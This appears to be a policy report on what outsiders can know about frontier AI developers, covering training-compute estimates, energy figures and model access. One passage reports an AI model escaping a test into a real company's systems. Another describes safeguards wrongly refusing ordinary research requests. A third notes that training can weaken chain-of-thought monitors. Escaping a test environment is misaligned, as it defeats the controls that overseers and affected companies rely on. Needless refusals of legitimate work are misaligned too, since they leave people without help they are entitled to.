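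The database had very few papers on some subjects. Only about 22 mentioned topics such as persuasion, flattery or addictive design, and none of those covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in total dealt with how companies moderate and filter their products' output, so a legislator who wanted to know whether such filters work would find little to read.

A keyword search can miss papers. The medical terms include "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a study of diagnosis that used none of the listed words would not be counted. Research from other universities is also missing. Even if the search missed half of the relevant papers, the true shares would be only about 9% and 12%, so the finding that few papers deal with these subjects is probably sound. The count can't show how many there should be.

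Strauss and colleagues think lack of access is one reason for the gap. Companies have logs of what users asked and what the models answered, along with reports of what went wrong. Outsiders have incident databases compiled largely from the press, and collections of chats that are old or heavily aggregated. The data companies release can also skew research. Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, Clio, covered people who used its app but not businesses that used its API. Anyone relying on its results would learn very little about, say, an insurer that had built Claude into its claims process.

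But the numbers don't show that lack of access caused the gap. Companies have the data, yet they publish a smaller share of papers on these subjects than universities do. If lack of data were the only obstacle, we would expect the reverse. Strauss and colleagues also blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize the harm its product does. They blame a preoccupation with existential risk too, which they think has drawn researchers towards the model itself and away from its everyday use. The two groups may neglect the same subjects for different reasons, with companies unwilling to publish and academics unable to get the data. A count of published papers can't distinguish a study that nobody did from one that a company did and didn't publish.

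Several of the neglected subjects can also be studied without company data. Anyone with a subscription can measure how often a chatbot invents legal citations, or run a persuasion experiment with paid volunteers. If academics rarely do this, the reason may be funding, fashion or what journal editors prefer to publish. Policymakers do need company logs to find out how many people a false citation reached and what those people did with it.

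### Does missing information lead to worse policy?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good source for the claim that developers have information everyone else lacks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows this gap company by company. There is also direct evidence that the gap harms research, though much of that evidence is from 2023 and concerns people who experiment on models.

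The harm to policy is almost entirely inferred. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers and third parties can't develop informed recommendations until they understand how companies use models internally. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding. To document the harm, someone would have to take an actual rule, show that its drafters lacked a particular fact, and show that they would have written the rule differently had they known it. This would be difficult, partly because legislators ignore many facts they do have, and none of the studies above attempts it.

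The summer of 2026 is the closest thing to a test case. In April, Claude got out of a test and into a real company's systems for the first time, and Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. Anyone who worked on rules for testing AI systems in the months between did so without knowing about the break-in. Knowing would probably have changed what they wrote, though nobody can say how.

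## How do outsiders estimate what is not published, and how wrong can they be?

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute by counting the operations that training requires, or by working out how many operations the developer's chips could have done in the time they ran. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate if the developer publishes the inputs, but without them the estimate can be off by a factor of ten or more. An error that large can make it hard to tell whether a law with a compute threshold covers a particular model.

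### Two ways to calculate training compute

Counting operations takes two facts about the model, and uses the rule that fitted GPT-3:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a model does roughly two operations with each of its parameters, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. If only part of the network works on each token (a "mixture of experts"), only the active parameters count.

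Meta published that Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together, and then by six, gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method uses facts about the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. It never reaches 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Individual runs vary more than that, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites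 figures from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

Estimators can also easily pick the wrong peak speed. Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, and data sheets sometimes list a higher speed that assumes a shortcut irrelevant to training. For one medical model, MedBERT, Epoch could not tell which precision the team had used, and the difference could change the estimate fourfold.

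Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. But developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders often have to use the hardware method.

### Which side of the line?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure.

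Suppose a developer announces that it trained a new model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gives no other details. Together the chips could do 10²⁰ operations per second at most. A researcher who assumes 40% utilisation and 30 days of training (2.592 million seconds) gets:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just over the American threshold, but the researcher guessed two of the four inputs. The table shows the results for other plausible guesses.

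| Utilisation | 20 days | 30 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 8.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |

The largest result is about twelve times the smallest. Five of the nine results are above California's threshold of 10²⁶ and four are below, so the researcher can't tell whether the state's law covers the model. The researcher can be confident that the model exceeds the EU threshold, because even the lowest result is more than three times as high.

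The most useful extra fact would be the training time. If training took 100 days, the model is over the American threshold whatever the utilisation, and if it took 20 days, the model is under it. How efficiently the chips ran affects the answer only if training took around 30 days.

A developer does not have the difficulty that outsiders have in estimating its compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let a company choose its own estimation method, as long as the company judges the result accurate to within 30%.

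An outsider also has to know which operations to count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. The EU guidelines also count compute used to generate artificial training data. In 2024, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues) listed as an open question which operations should be counted. At the time, the 10²⁶ figure appeared in a US executive order that has since been revoked. The laws now give partial answers, but an outsider who knows the size of the main run may still know nothing about the rest.

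### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch collects what a developer has said about a model in papers, blog posts and interviews, and fills the gaps with press reports, cost figures and comparisons with similar models. It then labels each estimate by how far off it might be. "Confident" means that Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 in either direction. For "Likely" the factor is 10, and for "Speculative" it is 31.

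When an estimate is close to a threshold, even the best of these labels is little help in telling which side the true value is on. A Confident estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP allows for anything from about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶.

The estimates below, except the one for Grok 4, come from Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from mid-2025.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
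| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports of hardware and training time |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware, training time, statements from xAI and Elon Musk |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with earlier Claude models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Hardware, training time, statements from xAI and Elon Musk |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3's resources, scaled up |

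Claude Opus 4 is a real case like the invented example. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, a range with 10²⁶ in the middle.

Epoch's methods page gives its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as an example of a Speculative one. Taken literally, a factor of 31 allows for anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lower end, GPT-4's training run would be only about twice as large as GPT-3's, which hardly anyone believes. The list of large models calls the same estimate "low-precision" and counts GPT-4 as over the EU threshold, which seems closer to what Epoch thinks.

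Epoch estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4 (one H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour). It puts the cost at $490 million, but warns that the xAI public statements behind its estimates "are often vague". At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, those hours would give 2.6–4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at typical utilisation. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 57% utilisation, which is high unless xAI did some of the training with less precise numbers. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether Grok 4 exceeds the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, since all these figures are well above it.

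#### Estimating compute from test scores

When outsiders know too little about the hardware, Epoch can sometimes estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

To test its estimation method, Epoch left out models with known compute and tried to recover their values. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the seven comparisons Epoch published put a model on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ but was estimated at 2.0 × 10²⁵. Both errors would have wrongly brought a model under the stricter EU rules. Five of the seven estimates were too high, but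 seven comparisons are too few to show a general bias.

Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because inference-time scaling also raises their scores. This excludes most current frontier models. For o1 and o3, it says only that OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch identified 33 models that it thought had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out.

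#### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute with every generation. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the company broke the pattern by focusing on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, a figure Epoch treats as a rough guide. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, so it applied these methods to a smaller model instead of waiting until it could apply them to one as large as GPT-4.5.

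The claim covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 took less, then OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 was below the 10²⁶ threshold that California adopted the following month. But Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. The newsletter illustrates its argument with a pretraining cost of around $200 million, and adds in a note that the true cost was probably only slightly below Grok 4's. At Grok 4's ratio of compute to cost, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold rather than below it.

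#### The closed models of 2026

Epoch doesn't seem to have published a training compute estimate for any of the leading closed models of 2026. In July 2026, it still listed Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, as the largest known training run, but there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about. xAI tied for last in the transparency index, but its founder talks publicly about its hardware, so outsiders have more information about it than about Anthropic or Google.

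OpenAI has released one useful fact about GPT-6 Astra, the size of its training run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called the run its largest yet, with more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, but in one place refers to 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so anyone who took that literally would overestimate the compute 72-fold.

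Neither article gives the training time or the utilisation. Each of these chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, two and a half times that of the chips in the invented example. Scaling up the table by that factor gives a range from 8.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the combination of the shortest training time and the lowest utilisation falls below 10²⁶, so Astra is very likely over the American threshold, though it is unclear by how much.

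### What outsiders can see from the street

Outsiders can get some evidence from the buildings, chips and power supplies that training needs. Satellite images, for example, show the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof, which gives an idea of how much power the chips inside can draw and so how many there are. Epoch uses such images, along with permits and company statements, to estimate the capacity of large sites. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used Epoch's database to calculate that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. The same approach can help with sites in countries where companies disclose even less. A November 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity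 of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Power permits are public in many places, and outsiders can compare them with the equipment on site. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American non-profit, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis, while the company's permit application covered 15. The count gave outsiders a better idea of the site's power supply than the application did.

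Chip sales give a rough total for the whole industry's AI compute, but the amount in use depends on how long buyers take to install the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute in use falls from the equivalent of about 16 million H100s to 12 million when Epoch assumes a longer delay. Trade records can also point to chip sales that nobody reported. Epoch's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though a mismatch in customs data can have more ordinary causes.

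This evidence is more useful for estimating a whole company's computing capacity. It doesn't give the training compute of a particular model, because a company can use the same chips for experiments, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The range is fairly narrow because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its chips draw. Google DeepMind's range is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and everything else. Epoch also says that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI, which seems a little strong because Anthropic's range goes up to 1.7 million and overlaps with OpenAI's.

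Open-weight models help outsiders estimate what closed models can do. Outsiders can run tests on open models that a closed developer would never allow, then estimate how far those models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months for the period since January 2026. So if a researcher finds that an open model can do something dangerous, the best closed models could probably do it a few months earlier. The gap varies by subject, and in October 2026 Epoch put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

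### How much electricity does a chatbot query use?

In 2023 a widely repeated estimate put the electricity used by one chatbot query at about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. It came from Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of digital technology, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. He got there by two routes, neither of which involved measuring a chatbot:

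- Alphabet's chairman had told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries multiplied an old figure for a Google search, 0.3 watt-hours, by ten. But the chairman was talking about money.
- An outside analysis of the servers behind ChatGPT implied that they used 564 megawatt-hours a day. Dividing this by an estimated 195 million requests gives 2.9 watt-hours each.

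The two results look as if they confirm each other, though both depend on thin evidence and could easily have been wrong together.

Policymakers then began using the number. In *Electricity 2024*, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, calculated that nine billion searches a day, at 2.9 watt-hours each, would need almost 10 terawatt-hours of extra electricity a year.

Later figures were much lower. In February 2025, Epoch estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 watt-hours, based on the likely size of the model, the length of its answers and the efficiency of newer chips. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In August, Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps.

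The company figures measure slightly different things. Altman didn't explain what he meant by an average query or whether he included cooling. Google published its method, which includes cooling and idle machines, but its figure is a median, so it doesn't reflect the few long requests that may use a large share of the electricity. Neither figure includes the energy used in training. Still, Epoch's estimate, made before either was published, was close to both, which is some evidence that careful estimation can work.

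De Vries's estimate of 3 watt-hours may have been reasonable for 2023, or even low, although it is roughly ten times Google's later figure. Google also said that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which would put the figure a year earlier at about 8 watt-hours. People kept using de Vries's estimate after the models and chips had changed, when nobody outside the companies had the data to correct it.

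### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million pay for?

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that gave a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data.

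The number became famous a month later, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators compared the number with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, and President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. In Washington, people argued over whether a Chinese company's success on such a small budget meant that US export controls on advanced chips had failed.

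DeepSeek's $5.6 million was the notional cost of renting chips for one training run. The billions spent by American companies included research, failed experiments, salaries, data centres and chips that would last for years. A fairer comparison is the cost of training one American model. Epoch records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". On that basis, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, which is impressive but much less than a thousandfold difference.

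Final training runs are also a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch estimates that they made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. DeepSeek's share may have been quite different. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the figure, and the servers were not used only for V3.

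DeepSeek disclosed much more about V3 than its American rivals did about their models, so secrecy about V3 itself did not cause this confusion. Its report gives 37 billion parameters active for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Multiplying their product by six gives an estimated training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The report also gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. At the H800's 16-bit peak speed, which is the same as the H100's, that many chip-hours would yield 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilisation. This utilisation is well within the normal range, so the published figures are consistent. An outsider could therefore be fairly sure that V3's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold, while knowing very little about what DeepSeek had spent in total.

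### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Outside estimates are mostly accurate enough for questions about the whole industry. An estimate that is off by a factor of three is good enough for choosing between a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and one of 10²⁶, and for tracking growth, since Epoch finds that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Forecasters can use the same data to predict how many models a law will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) does this for both thresholds up to 2028, using more than 450 models in Epoch's database. Epoch itself projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2027, up from one in February 2025.

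These forecasts can include only models whose compute someone has managed to estimate, a limitation that better calculations won't remove. If the leading developers stay silent, the trend will depend increasingly on open models and on companies whose executives are willing to talk. Data on utilisation is already scarce, and Epoch had estimates for only 22 models when it studied what drives the growth in compute.

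When a law applies only to models above a compute threshold, outside estimates can show whether a particular model is covered only if it is far from the threshold. Outsiders can tell that Grok 4 is above 10²⁶ without knowing its exact compute. They can't say confidently whether Claude Opus 4 or GPT-4.5 is, so a regulator could not rely on their estimates for those models. A developer that wanted to avoid the rules would also have a reason to stop just below the threshold, where outside estimates are least able to show whether a model is covered.

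The frontier eventually moves past any fixed threshold, but such cases can last more than a year. A Confident estimate can't show whether a model is above the threshold if the model is between a third of the threshold and three times it. At fivefold growth a year, the frontier takes about 16 months to cross that range. For a Likely estimate, the range is a hundredfold and takes nearly three years to cross. Smaller developers would then pass through the same range later.

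Better estimates of training compute would not answer the objection that it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that more and more of a system's ability comes from inference-time scaling and from the tools and software around the model. They cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers gave it a better way to combine many attempts at an answer. GPT-5 would also support this argument if Epoch is right about it. Goemans and colleagues still want rules for models, along with rules for developers and for the systems built on top of the models.

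Outside estimates can still give a regulator grounds to ask a developer for its records. If the estimate is four times the threshold and the company says the law does not apply, the company needs to explain the discrepancy. If the estimate is right at the threshold, at 1.0 × 10²⁶, the regulator needs the company's own count, or at least the number of days the chips ran.

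## How much more does an insider know?

Someone who can't estimate a fact from outside could, in principle, learn it by taking a job at the company. The overall gain is hard to measure, but *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck Shlegeris and Anders Woodruff, 2026) suggests that an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, made the estimate, and Woodruff edited the post.

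### The crystal ball

Shlegeris estimates that the private information he would normally get as an employee of a frontier developer would be as useful to him in making AI go well as knowing today everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. That future knowledge includes rumours as well as published material. He leaves out the other benefits of the job, such as being able to use the newest models.

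He considers three kinds of knowledge, and thinks safety practice is the most important. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave as intended, what goes wrong, and how the company prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned. These reactions aren't exactly secret, but they are hard to judge from outside and may differ between companies.

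Second, insiders learn about new capabilities before outsiders do. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed as Q*, to the release in September 2024. Both delays are much longer than 2.5 months, but Shlegeris thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Even when Anthropic held back Mythos, it published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Insiders can also be surprised, as the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been by its success.

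Shlegeris puts algorithms last. He thinks companies have few technical secrets, since open-weight models are not far behind, and that most of the secrets they do have don't matter for safety. He gives three exceptions:

- OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains.
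- OpenAI was secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in a chain of thought.

Outsiders now know most of what matters about all three. Shlegeris would still like to know how much training also shapes the chain of thought. This matters to policy researchers because monitors that read the chain of thought are less reliable if training has taught the model to make it look good.

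### How solid is the estimate?

Shlegeris isn't very sure of his figure and would like someone to do a proper survey. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, but he doesn't say how many he asked or how he chose them. Some told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment, while others said it had made little difference.

Shlegeris's estimate also depends on why he wants the information, which is to reduce risks from AI. Someone drafting a compute threshold would probably rank the three areas differently. Shlegeris thinks alignment research can mostly do without the details of training, but the person drafting a threshold needs to know each model's training compute. None of his three areas includes usage data, which matters a good deal for policy.

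Seeing future public information also doesn't help with facts that companies never publish. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, and outsiders were still estimating it years later. A researcher who had seen two years ahead would have found better estimates, but not OpenAI's own figure. Shlegeris can still value such a fact by asking how much other future knowledge he would accept in its place. But a researcher who has to tell a legislature whether a law covers a particular model can't substitute other knowledge for the missing fact, no matter how far ahead they can see.

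### Contacts and rumour

Shlegeris's figure is low partly because he talks to company researchers all the time and already hears a lot informally. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what seem to be important secrets. He also often hears about one company from friends at another, because some companies are good at tracking rumours about their rivals.

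A policy researcher without such contacts would gain more from the job. If rumours reach Shlegeris two months before anyone publishes the same facts, what he will know in 2.5 months would take about 4.5 months to reach someone who reads only published material. The job would therefore be worth about 4.5 months to that person. The two-month lag is invented, but any lag would raise the figure.

Outsiders have sometimes got access to models informally too. In the discussion of Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), one commenter recalls that in about 2023 people could access GPT-4's base model, the version before post-training, by sending a message on Slack. Another says unreleased models are now much harder to access and may require government approval.

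Rumours are hard to use in policy work. A researcher can't cite one in evidence to a legislature, and often can't check it without exposing the person who passed it on. Rumours also spread through friendships, so a researcher who lives far from the companies, or criticises them, probably hears fewer. A rumour can still help a researcher decide what to look into, or keep them from publishing a mistake. One researcher in Bucknall and Trager's study had assumed that a developer trained its model in a particular way, and would have benefited from hearing sooner that it had not.

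### What the estimate leaves out

Some readers of Shlegeris's post thought he had undervalued the job. One said that employees learn more by running experiments and questioning colleagues who have run them than by passively receiving the same information. Another pointed out that people inside a company work on ideas years before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but this reader found them a much better guide than what people post on Twitter.

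The same reader had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from public research, and couldn't reconcile this with open models being so close behind. Another reader thought that open models look closer than they are because their developers concentrate on coding and agentic tasks, where the gap is smallest, and may do less to keep test questions out of the training data. If that is right, the companies may have more secrets than Shlegeris thinks.

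A reader replied that companies are already fairly open about character training, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave and Anthropic has written about its models' characters. This only partly answers Shlegeris, who complained that little is known about how the companies carry out the training.

Working at a company can also narrow a person's view. Staff who believe they already know how to achieve some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have dismissed start-ups. A commenter on the discussion thread *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's staff are isolating themselves intellectually in a company with huge financial incentives to believe certain things, such as that rapid AI progress is inevitable. The commenter adds that the staff can't discuss most details of their work with outsiders, which would be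 a serious drawback for a policy researcher who wanted to publish.

### The gap in model access

According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a piece of career advice, employees get stronger models, more compute, better infrastructure for experiments and stronger collaborators, as well as information. Nardo focuses on the models. If AI systems do more and more of the research, outside organisations with older models will fall behind however well informed they are. Nardo thinks giving outsiders the same models as employees might be worth more than increasing the outside organisations' staff tenfold.

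The argument is about using models to get work done, rather than studying them. Nardo gives five reasons why outsiders might have worse models to work with, starting with the one expected to matter most:

1. **Non-release.** A developer never releases its best models, or shares them only with selected partners.
2. **Delay.** Outsiders get the model eventually, but employees have been using it for months.
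3. **Safeguards.** The public version refuses requests that the internal version would accept.
4. **Cost.** The model is too expensive for outsiders, or the developer limits how much they can use it.
5. **Elicitation.** Employees can get more out of the model, for example by fine-tuning it for their own tasks.

When Nardo wrote this in July 2026, the public could not buy the most powerful models. Nardo expected models as capable as Mythos to become available within weeks, but thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that they would be the last generation that nearly anyone could buy. That has not happened so far. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is mainly for organisations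 that pass a verification programme.

Nardo expects delays to grow, mainly because governments will have more say over releases. There are signs of this in the United States. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump has signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of frontier models and early access to them. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that his administration also asked OpenAI to stagger a release because of security concerns.

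Cost is currently not much of an obstacle to having AI models read documents. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for its predecessor, so giving it a 100,000-token legislative bill costs 80 cents. Cost would be an obstacle to running thousands of agents for weeks, but Nardo thinks philanthropists could pay for that if developers charged outsiders no more than the models cost to run.

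### Do safeguards get in the way of policy work?

Nardo doubted that safeguards would contribute much to the gap, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers that refusals were blocking their work. Several commenters then complained. A researcher at Forethought, which works on strategy for the arrival of advanced AI, reported that safeguards had blocked their work "reasonably often" during about five days of using Fable. They were only reviewing documents and thinking through arguments, and were sure that none of it involved cybersecurity or AI development. This is one person's account, but the work sounds much like governance research.

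Another commenter asked Fable about a Forethought paper's argument that the human brain is "undertrained" by the standards of AI scaling laws, and the system immediately switched them to an older model. A third person tried to find out why. Fable explained the paper without trouble but triggered the safeguard when it began writing about spiking neural networks, which are modelled on the brain. A biology filter may have been triggered by mistake. Fable could discuss the same networks when the commenter used it through the API.

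Experiences also varied among people doing technical work. One commenter stopped using Fable for research on an unusual model design after it refused a request and then a second attempt at it. Another had used about two million tokens on experiments with small models without being blocked.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. The Forethought researcher used an earlier version, so it isn't clear how much better they would fare now.

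### What would a few months' delay cost?

Nardo guesses that public models will be three to six months behind the best internal ones. Nardo illustrates what that gap could mean with a forecast of "uplift", which is roughly how many times faster AI software research goes with a model's help.

| Date | Milestone | Best internal model | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
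| June 2028 | AI automates all coding | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× |
| February 2029 | AI outperforms top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

In June 2028, someone using the best model would work 1.4 times as fast as someone three months behind, and by May 2029, 20 times as fast. Nardo describes the gap as growing "from 2x to 60x", but the last row of the table shows a gap of almost 190 times for a six-month delay.

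The gap grows like this only if progress keeps accelerating. If uplift doubled every three months, someone three months behind would always have half the uplift of someone with the best model. In the forecast, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same three-month delay leaves them with a smaller and smaller fraction of that uplift.

The figures come from a computer model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that predicts when AI will reach such milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which matches the first row of the table. The date is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one parameter, which controls whether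 progress accelerates, can move it from 2028 to 2049. The uplift of 2.8 at that point is also an output of the model, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and nobody has measured it.

Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research. If interviews and meetings take up half of a policy researcher's week, even an infinitely fast model can only double their output. They also can't learn a developer's training compute from a better model if the developer has never published it. For governance researchers, the missing information probably matters more for now than the lack of a better model. That could change if models came to do most of the analysis and drafting.

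### If one company pulled ahead

Shlegeris expects employees' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. But he thinks the advantage could grow again if one company's models sped up its own research enough to give it a secure lead. The company would then have less reason to release its best models, and could use them internally while selling weaker ones. Nardo thinks it more likely than not that developers won't put AI systems better than human AI researchers on general sale until they have built superintelligence. One commenter asked how companies would keep their revenue growing without selling better models. Nardo replied that they could perhaps rely on wider use of existing models, and raise money from the government or through private demonstrations to investors.

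Companies might also hold models back because they are dangerous. Mills reported such fears in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced such a decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier.

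Both gaps would widen if a leading company stopped releasing its best models. Outsiders would have to work with weaker models and would learn less about what the company had built. Shlegeris warns that the rumours might also stop, and that the public might have a say only after the company had made irreversible decisions.

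## Why do developers withhold details, and can they share them safely?

Developers have good reasons to keep some technical information secret, such as the layout of their security systems or the prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon. Governance researchers often need only totals and summaries, such as a model's training compute or the number of times models escaped from tests, and the reasons for secrecy are much weaker for these. For the sensitive details, researchers have proposed ways of letting a few outsiders see them under strict controls, though so far mostly technical evaluators have benefited.

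### The case for secrecy

Developers have the clearest reason to withhold information when it would help someone cause mass harm. A full report on a model's biological abilities might include the test questions, the correct answers, and the prompts that got past the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity even the questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish widely. The result can be sensitive too, because a company that announces its model gives experts serious help with a pathogen also tells malicious people which model is worth stealing.

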